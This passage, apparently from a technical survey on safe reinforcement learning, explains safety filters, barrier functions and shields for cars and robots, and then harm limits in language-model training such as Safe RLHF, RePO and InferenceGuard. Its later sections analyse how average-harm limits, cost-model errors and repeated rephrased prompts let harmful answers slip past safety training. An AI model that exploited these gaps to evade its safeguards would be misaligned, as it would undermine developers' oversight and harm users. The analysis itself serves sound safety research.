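A *safety filter* checks each action that the task policy proposes. The least restrictive kind executes the action if the next state is in the safe set and otherwise substitutes the safest action available. Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second and its task policy always proposes continuing at 10 m/s. The filter allows this at 12 meters and at 11 meters, then brakes as hard as possible at 10 meters, so the passengers feel no slowing before the emergency stop. Rao and colleagues note that if the task policy keeps proposing actions that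 would leave the safe set, the filter keeps overriding it and the motion becomes jerky.

A *control barrier function* makes the intervention more gradual. It is a function h(s) that is at least 0 in safe states, and the controller may let it shrink only by a certain fraction η per step:

h(s′) ≥ (1 − η) h(s).

The controller takes the action closest to the task policy's proposal among those that satisfy this condition. For the car, h can be x − v²/10. At a steady 10 m/s, h falls by 1 every tenth of a second. With η = 0.1, the condition allows this only if h is at least 10, so the car must begin to slow down 20 meters from the wall. If it were still moving at 10 m/s 15 meters from the wall, it would have to brake at about 2.5 m/s². With η = 1, the rule becomes the least restrictive filter.

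Engineers often design functions of this kind by hand. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) trains a highway-driving policy with a safety index that rises as another vehicle gets closer or approaches faster. The paper does not prove that the index keeps the car within the true safe set. Such proofs matter because a simple index can work at low speeds and fail at higher ones. For example, a rule that requires one meter of distance for each m/s of closing speed protects the car in the braking example up to 10 m/s, but at 20 m/s it requires only 20 meters when the car needs 40.

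The term *shield* covers various systems that block actions at run time. Tomashevskiy sets a limit for each step by dividing the remaining cost budget by the number of steps left, and tightens this limit in dense traffic. With a total budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1. If the car uses 5 in the first 20 steps, the limit falls to about 0.06. When a proposed action would exceed the limit, the shield chooses the action with the lowest predicted risk from being close to other vehicles.

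In four simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. Cars with the shield often drove closer to other vehicles than cars without it, so larger gaps alone do not explain the reduction. The proof that every action stays within the limit assumes that an acceptable fallback always exists, but a car 8 meters from the wall has none. Measuring only how close the car is now may not reveal the danger in time. This may explain some of the remaining collisions.

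### What each method must know

| Method | What it requires | What can happen if this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with a computed safe set | A model of the dynamics and a range for the disturbances | It intervenes too late |
| Barrier function | A condition that some action can always meet, and a model of how actions affect it | It approves an unsafe action or finds no permissible one |
| Shield with a fallback | A good measure of risk and an acceptable fallback in every state | It has nothing safe to substitute |
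| Learned safety value | Enough varied experience to estimate the value accurately | It classifies dangerous states as safe |

On a wet road, the car might brake at only 4 m/s², so it would need 12.5 meters to stop from 10 m/s. A filter that assumes 5 m/s² doesn't brake until the car is 10 meters from the wall, so the car hits it at 4.5 m/s. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai warn that engineers often compute safe sets in advance as if they knew the dynamics perfectly. Their method starts with a cautious set and revises it as the robot gathers data.

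Zhao and colleagues describe a barrier method that combines a known approximate model with a statistical model of its errors. The safety guarantee depends on both models, because the statistical model's uncertainty estimates must be correct. Methods that learn a safety value don't need these models, but they can formally guarantee safety only if the learned value is exactly right. One of them, the Unrolling Safety Layer, reached zero violations after training on a range of benchmarks, although the accuracy of its learned value would be hard to prove.

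The two approaches also differ during training. A filter built on a good model can protect a robot from its first trial. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), a real quadrotor learned a controller by trial and error without crashing. Its filter used a simple point-mass model and also intervened when new observations reduced confidence in that model. A learned safety value, by contrast, is least accurate at the start of training. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that estimating this value takes many samples, which is a problem when a robot can make only a few attempts.

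### A safety value that caps the task value

A filter corrects a task policy that was unaware of it. Rao and colleagues instead train one policy for both purposes, by using the safety value as a cap on the task value. Leaving out disturbances, their *joint Bellman equation* is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min{r, K·g(s)} + γ min{r + E[max Q(s′, a′)], K·S(s, a)}.

Q is the joint value of action a in state s, r is the reward, which is never negative, and S is the safety value of the current policy after that action. K is a scaling factor that makes margins comparable with rewards. The table shows how the cap works, ignoring the small first term:

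| Action | Task value | Safety value | Capped value, K = 1 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 50 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −500 |
| Brake gently | 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Brake hard | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |

Both values of K rule out the unsafe action, but with K = 1, the agent brakes hard because the cap hides the difference in task value between the two safe actions. With K = 1,000, it chooses the better safe action.

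Rao and colleagues prove that, for finitely many states, actions and disturbances, learning converges to a policy that stays in the safe set with probability one and earns the highest return any safe policy can. The proof has several conditions. The safety value must learn much faster than the joint value and must correctly give a negative value to actions that can leave the safe set. Learning must also come close enough to a safe solution, and K must be at least

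(2 − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ) δ),

where R_max is the largest reward per step and δ is the smallest safety value that any safe policy reaches. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. If a safe policy can go right up to the boundary, as when the car stops exactly at the wall, δ is 0 and no finite K is enough for this result. The policy can still be safe, but it may earn less than the best safe policy. The theorem also says nothing about safety during training.

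In a small test, Rao and colleagues could compute every value exactly. An object moving along a line had to stay between −1 and 1, but the reward was highest at 1.2. None of the controllers violated the constraint, and the table shows how much return each one lost compared with the best safe policy.

| Controller | Mean loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint policy, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint policy, K = 10,000 | 0.54 | 3.0 |
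| Joint policy, K = 1,000 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| Highest task value among safe actions | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Least restrictive filter | 0.45 | 0.82 |

The joint policy was perfect at the highest K, but at the other settings it did worse than a separate task policy with a filter. When the safe set is exact, the filter reduces performance only slightly here.

### Near-zero violations with neural networks

For larger problems, Rao and colleagues approximate the values with neural networks, and the theorem no longer applies. They tested this version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary pushed the robot to make it fall or exceed a speed limit. Each result covers 1,500 episodes, 300 for each of five training runs. The Lagrangian agent had a cost limit of 0.

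| Task | JointSAC: return | Cost | Safety filter: return | Cost | SAC-Lagrangian: return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 | 0.03 | 1,170 | 0.00 | 755 | 0.40 |
| Walker2d | 2,870 | 0.00 | 973 | 0.00 | 701 | 0.27 |
| Ant Velocity (v1) | 941 | 0.00 | 633 | 0.00 | 582 | 0.97 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity (v1) | 2,238 | 0.00 | 1,152 | 0.00 | 1,687 | 0.47 |
| Walker2d Velocity (v1) | 2,057 | 0.02 | 576 | 0.21 | 433 | 0.60 |

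A mean cost of 0.03 on Hopper is about 45 violations in 1,500 episodes. JointSAC's mean cost rounded to 0.00 on seven of the 11 tasks, which could still mean up to seven unsafe steps on each. The safety filter's mean cost also rounded to 0.00 on seven tasks, but its worst result was 0.35. JointSAC's clearest advantage over the filter was its return, which was up to 3.6 times as high. Since the filter lost so little in the exact test, much of this gap may come from how the networks learn rather than from filtering itself.

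Rao and colleagues chose K separately for each kind of robot, setting it as high as they could without causing violations or unstable training. They also chose the strength of the adversary's pushes, and report that stronger pushes led to many violations under every algorithm. The low costs therefore apply to disturbances of about the strength they chose.

### Safe Score Matching

A car approaching an obstacle in the middle of the road can safely steer left or right, but not drive straight ahead. Many learning algorithms choose actions from a bell curve around a single average. If both directions are good, the average may fall between them and send the car toward the obstacle.

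*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) therefore uses a diffusion policy, which starts from a random action and refines it in several steps, so it can learn to go either way. In states that a learned reachability value classifies as safe, training moves the policy toward actions with higher reward, but only among actions that the value also classifies as safe. In other states, training moves the policy toward actions that reduce the worst future violation.

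According to a proposition in the paper, if the safety value is never off by more than ε, the method can mistake an unsafe state for a safe one only when the state's true value is within ε of the boundary. Requiring an extra margin of ε prevents these mistakes. In the car example, if the error could be as large as 1 meter, the car would start braking at 11 meters instead of 10. But Li and colleagues do not know ε for their networks, and they used no extra margin in the experiments.

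They compared the method with four others on two tasks in which a simulated robot must stay below a speed limit. The table gives means over five training runs. The cost is the number of steps above the speed limit in a 1,000-step episode. RAC and RESPO also use reachability values, while CAL and ALGD limit the average cost to 25.

| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | Cost | Swimmer: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
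| Safe Score Matching | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |
| RESPO | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| RAC | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |
| CAL | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
| ALGD | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |

Agents trained with CAL and ALGD were allowed to speed for 25 steps per episode, so their higher costs are unsurprising. But requiring safety at every step does not ensure that the trained agent achieves it. RAC has this requirement, yet two of its five HalfCheetah agents broke the speed limit almost all the time because their Lagrange multiplier had fallen to about zero.

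In a test with a simulated nine-variable quadrotor, 2.2% of 500 episodes contained a violation. When the method used 32 nearby actions instead of 8 to assess whether a state was safe, there were no violations, but the drone ended farther from its target, with an error of 0.45 instead of 0.32.

Another experiment separates the effect of the diffusion policy from that of the state-wise constraint. A simulated car drove to goals around hazards that were in the same places in every episode. Safe Score Matching had a mean reward of 36.1 and a mean cost of 1.00, with no violations in 93.5% of episodes. With an ordinary Lagrange multiplier and a cost limit of 0, a diffusion policy had a reward of 36.3 and a cost of 1.27, while a bell-curve policy had a reward of 29.0 and a cost of 5.67. Most of the improvement on this task therefore seems to come from the diffusion policy.

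### The price of a guarantee

A designer can protect the car on wet roads by computing the safe set for the weakest braking it might have. If that is 4 m/s², the car must keep 12.5 meters from the wall at 10 m/s, even on a dry road where 10 meters would be enough. On ice, the car might brake at only 2 m/s² and need 25 meters, so a filter that assumes at least 4 m/s² would let it crash at 7 m/s. Designing for 2 m/s² would prevent this, but the car would have to keep 25 meters away at that speed in all weather unless it could measure how slippery the road is.

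It is harder to set limits on what people might do than on how a car brakes. If a pedestrian could appear 2 meters ahead at any moment, the car could never exceed about 4.5 m/s, or 16 km/h, even if it reacted instantly. If a pedestrian could appear at any distance, no moving car would be in the safe set. The designer therefore has to assume some limit on what people do, and the guarantee does not cover a child who runs out faster than assumed. Random disturbances with no upper limit cause the same problem, and the designer must then accept a small probability of failure.

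A smoother response also requires more space. In the example, the car starts braking twice as far from the wall with the barrier function as with the least restrictive filter. That much space is easy to find on an empty road, but the car may rarely have it in dense traffic.

Whether the modeling effort is worthwhile depends on how well engineers understand the system. They can measure how well a car brakes and use a filter to prevent avoidable collisions, whatever the learned policy proposes. A household robot that handles unfamiliar objects is a harder case. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined, continuous safety margin and full knowledge of the current state, both of which are often hard to obtain outside a simulator. Learning a safety value from data removes the need to write down the dynamics, but someone still has to define what counts as danger, and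 the robot must be able to sense it.

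## Average harm limits in the training of language models

No instrument measures whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, so researchers who apply constrained Markov decision processes to language models train a second model to score harm, and most of them limit the average score. Safe answers can score below zero and offset harmful ones, so a language model can meet a limit of 0 and still answer many prompts harmfully.

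### Safe RLHF

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to adjust a language model after its initial training on text. People compare answers to the same prompt, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers with a high predicted reward. But helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a more complete answer is both more helpful and more harmful.

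In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treated the prompt as the starting state and the answer as the policy's output. They trained one model to score the answer's helpfulness, R, and a separate *cost model* to score its harm, C. Crowdworkers labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and also ranked answers to the same prompt by harm. The cost model learned from these labels and rankings to give harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

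The original goal was to maximize helpfulness while keeping C at or below 0 for every answer to every prompt. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)]

subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d.

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer and d is the limit, which is 0 in the simplest case. Training uses the same kind of Lagrangian loop as for robots.

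"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" applied a limit on average harm in three rounds of training to Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot. After the first round, the training also included prompts that had been found to provoke harmful answers. According to crowdworkers, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the answers also became more helpful. Some of this improvement may come from the new prompts and human judgments collected between rounds, not from the limit.

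### How safe answers offset harmful ones

Suppose a model answers ten prompts. Nine answers have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of +8, so the average is (−9 + 8)/10 = −0.1, which passes a limit of 0. The example of the robot at the loading dock showed how an average over starting states can hide a dangerous one. Negative scores make this worse, because each safe answer allows more harm in other answers.

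With non-negative costs, an average limit of 0 forbids every violation. In Safe RLHF, however, the cost model gives negative scores to answers it classifies as safe and positive scores to those it classifies as harmful, so the same limit allows some harmful answers. If every safe answer scores −a and every harmful one scores +b, up to a/(a + b) of the answers can be harmful. That share is 11% when a = 1 and b = 8, and 89% when a = 8 and b = 1.

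A very negative score doesn't mean that an answer does a lot of good. The part of the training that uses safety labels treats 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ) as the probability that an answer with score c is harmful. Lowering a score from −5 to −10 reduces this probability from 0.7% to almost zero, which hardly matters to the user. But it lets another answer's score rise from −2 to +3 without changing the average, which raises that answer's probability of harm from 12% to 95%.

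A language model can meet a limit on average harm while still giving many unsafe answers, because its safer answers offset them. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In one experiment, the starting model's average harm score was already under the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit didn't make it safer.

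### Counting only the harmful part

Peng and colleagues replace each score C with max(C, 0), so safe answers count as 0 and can't offset harmful ones. In the ten-prompt example, the average becomes 0.8 instead of −0.1. A limit of 0 again requires every answer to be safe according to the cost model.

Peng and colleagues' algorithm, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), trains for helpfulness on all answers and penalizes harm only on those that the cost model classifies as unsafe. The penalty's weight can never fall, which brings back some difficulties of a zero limit, so they cap the weight.

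The table shows the results for two small models. The cost model and GPT-4 judged mostly different prompts, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Starting model | Further training | Average harm score | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
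| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average harm score was far below 0, yet almost one answer in four was harmful. RePO reduced this to fewer than one in eleven. It also lowered the average considerably, so the improvement may not come only from preventing safe answers from offsetting harmful ones. The test is lenient because the cost model used to judge the answers also supplied the harm scores during training.

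### Checking an answer while the model writes it

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and limits the total measured harm of each answer as the model writes it. Its system, InferenceGuard, tracks the remaining harm budget, as Sauté RL does for robots. It generates several continuations, a block of text at a time, and keeps the best ones. A continuation gets a large penalty if it uses up the budget or if a small neural network predicts that it will.

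An optimal policy provably stays within the budget with probability one if costs are never negative and some policy can achieve this. In practice, the search tries a limited number of continuations and may not find a safe one. With a budget of 10, 91.04% of answers from Alpaca-7B stayed within it, as did 100% of answers from Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been through safety training. These results count an answer as safe if its total cost is at most 10, so a safe answer could still contain some harm.

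*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method closer to a safety filter. The method learns the boundaries of a safe set from examples labeled safe or unsafe, then steers unsafe outputs back inside. Unlike a robot's safe set, which depends on what can happen next, this set depends on which examples people labeled safe.

### Newer limits on harm

Limits on average harm remain common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a limit as the standard form of constrained RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the same trade-off between reward and average cost while a frozen model generates text. Other recent work changes how developers test the average, or which answers the limit applies to.

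Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test on prompts held back from training. The algorithm returns a model only if an upper confidence bound on its average harm is within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. In 30 trials, it never returned a model whose average was too high. But the test would usually approve a model that gives one harmful answer in ten, if its scores were distributed as in the earlier example. Their mean is −0.1 and their standard deviation is 2.7. With 4,000 test prompts and 90% confidence, the upper bound would be about

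−0.1 + 1.28 × 2.7/√4,000 = −0.045,

which is below 0. More test prompts would make approval more certain, because the average really is under the limit.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained model's whole distribution of harm scores with the original model's. The method sorts both sets of scores from lowest to highest and adds up the improvements at each position. The total must reach a set amount, and the designer can give more weight to the worst answers, as CVaR does.

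This constraint can also be met while some scores get worse, because a worse score at any position counts as zero instead of reducing the total. With equal weights, if 90% of positions improve by 20 points and the worst 10% fall by 50, the total is 18, which would exceed the 10 required in the experiments. Chittepu and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on such declines disappearing, and report that they typically do towards the end of training.

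According to the cost model, 55% of the original model's answers were safe. Safe RLHF with a limit of −10 raised this to 93%, and the CVaR version of the new method raised it to 97%. The version with equal weights reached 92%, so the new constraint helped on this measure only when the worst answers had extra weight. On HarmBench, a set of prompts written to provoke harm, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. This difference is small compared with the variation between training runs.

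*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) addresses a later problem, in which a model loses some of its safety training when it is trained for a new task. The paper uses 5,000 stored pairs of prompts and safe answers. For each pair, it measures how much less likely the model becomes to give the safe answer, using Δ, the rise in the answer's negative log-probability. Its chance constraint lets Δ exceed 0.1 for at most 5% of the pairs.

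A count of pairs over a threshold gives a learning algorithm no gradient to follow, so they replace it with an upper bound. With their settings, each pair contributes

max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0) = max(10Δ, 0).

The average contribution must be at most 0.05, which in practice limits the average deterioration, with any improvement counted as zero, much as RePO does with harm scores. The algorithm changes each training update as little as possible to stay within the limit, using a rule borrowed from control barrier functions.

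In the main experiments, half of the 1,000 examples for the new task were harmful. The table shows results when the new task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative. It gives how often an automatic classifier rated three models' answers to 700 harmful prompts as harmful.

| Model | Original | After safety training | After ordinary training on the new task | After constrained training on the new task |
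|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

The constraint kept harm close to its level before the new task. But for the two larger models, the safety training had increased harm, and the constraint preserved that increase. A 5% limit on deterioration therefore doesn't limit harmful answers to 5%. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the constraint covers a fixed set of stored answers, and suggest scoring the model's own answers instead.

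### When a harmful answer resembles a collision

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) describes even infrequent dangerous outputs as unacceptable, yet recommends CMDPs, which limit harm only on average. Whether an average limit is suitable depends on the harm. If a chatbot is occasionally rude, the developer can apologize, correct it and aim for a lower rate. Refusing every prompt that might lead to a rude reply would do more harm, because people would lose useful answers.

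Leaking someone's medical records is much more like a collision, because the leak can't be undone and the person harmed may never have used the chatbot. Instructions for a serious attack are similar, since one correct answer may be enough and people can copy it. Chittepu and colleagues' 2026 paper suggests that a medical system may need almost zero tolerance for harmful outputs, while a general assistant can accept more.

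Language models also face people who deliberately look for failures. Someone who wants a harmful answer can rephrase the prompt and try again. If each attempt independently had a 2.45% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is about 92%. The average over other users' prompts would not reflect this risk. Chittepu and colleagues' 2025 guarantee assumes that the distribution of prompts stays the same after training, and they note that users who rephrase prompts to avoid detection could weaken it.

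A developer can check a language model's complete answer before anyone sees it, and can usually replace it with a refusal, whereas a car cannot pause in the middle of a turn. This advantage over driving is smaller when the model acts directly, for example by running code that deletes files. The developer then has to check each action before it happens.

### Errors in the harm score

All these limits apply to what a model or stored example measures, not to harm itself. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model matched the crowdworkers' safety labels on 85.83% of test answers, so some answers could be harmful even if every answer scored below 0.

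In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) trace some of the cost model's errors to how it learns from rankings. Five answers to a prompt give ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels. The comparisons raise the cost of the less safe of two harmless answers, possibly above 0, which marks it as unsafe. They also found that the cost model reacted to individual words. When an answer told a novelist that picking a lock without a lockpick is unrealistic and that the character should call a locksmith, the model classified it as unsafe.

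The replacement by Pandit and colleagues learns only from safety labels and gives scores between 0 and 1. It agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. Because its scores can't be negative, safe answers can no longer cancel harmful ones, but the limit still applies to an average. Nine answers with a score of 0.05 and one with a score of 0.95 would average 0.14 and stay under a limit of 0.2. Pandit and colleagues state that their method enforces safety in expectation, not for each answer.

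Rankings alone can't determine which harm score separates safe answers from harmful ones, because adding 10 to every score would leave the rankings unchanged. A limit of 0 therefore has no fixed meaning in Chittepu and colleagues' 2025 method, which trains only on rankings.

A designer who knew the largest possible error could require a safety margin of that size. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) assumes an error bound that varies with the prompt and answer. Unusual prompts may need a larger margin, and people trying to get around the safety training are likely to use such prompts.

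Checking many candidate answers can also concentrate the errors. Suppose that for one such prompt, 99% of the candidates are harmful, and the check approves every safe candidate but also 5% of the harmful ones. About 83% of the approved candidates are then harmful. Generating more candidates raises the chance that one passes but doesn't change this share. A second check with the same error rate would reduce the harmful share to about 20% if its mistakes were independent of the first's.
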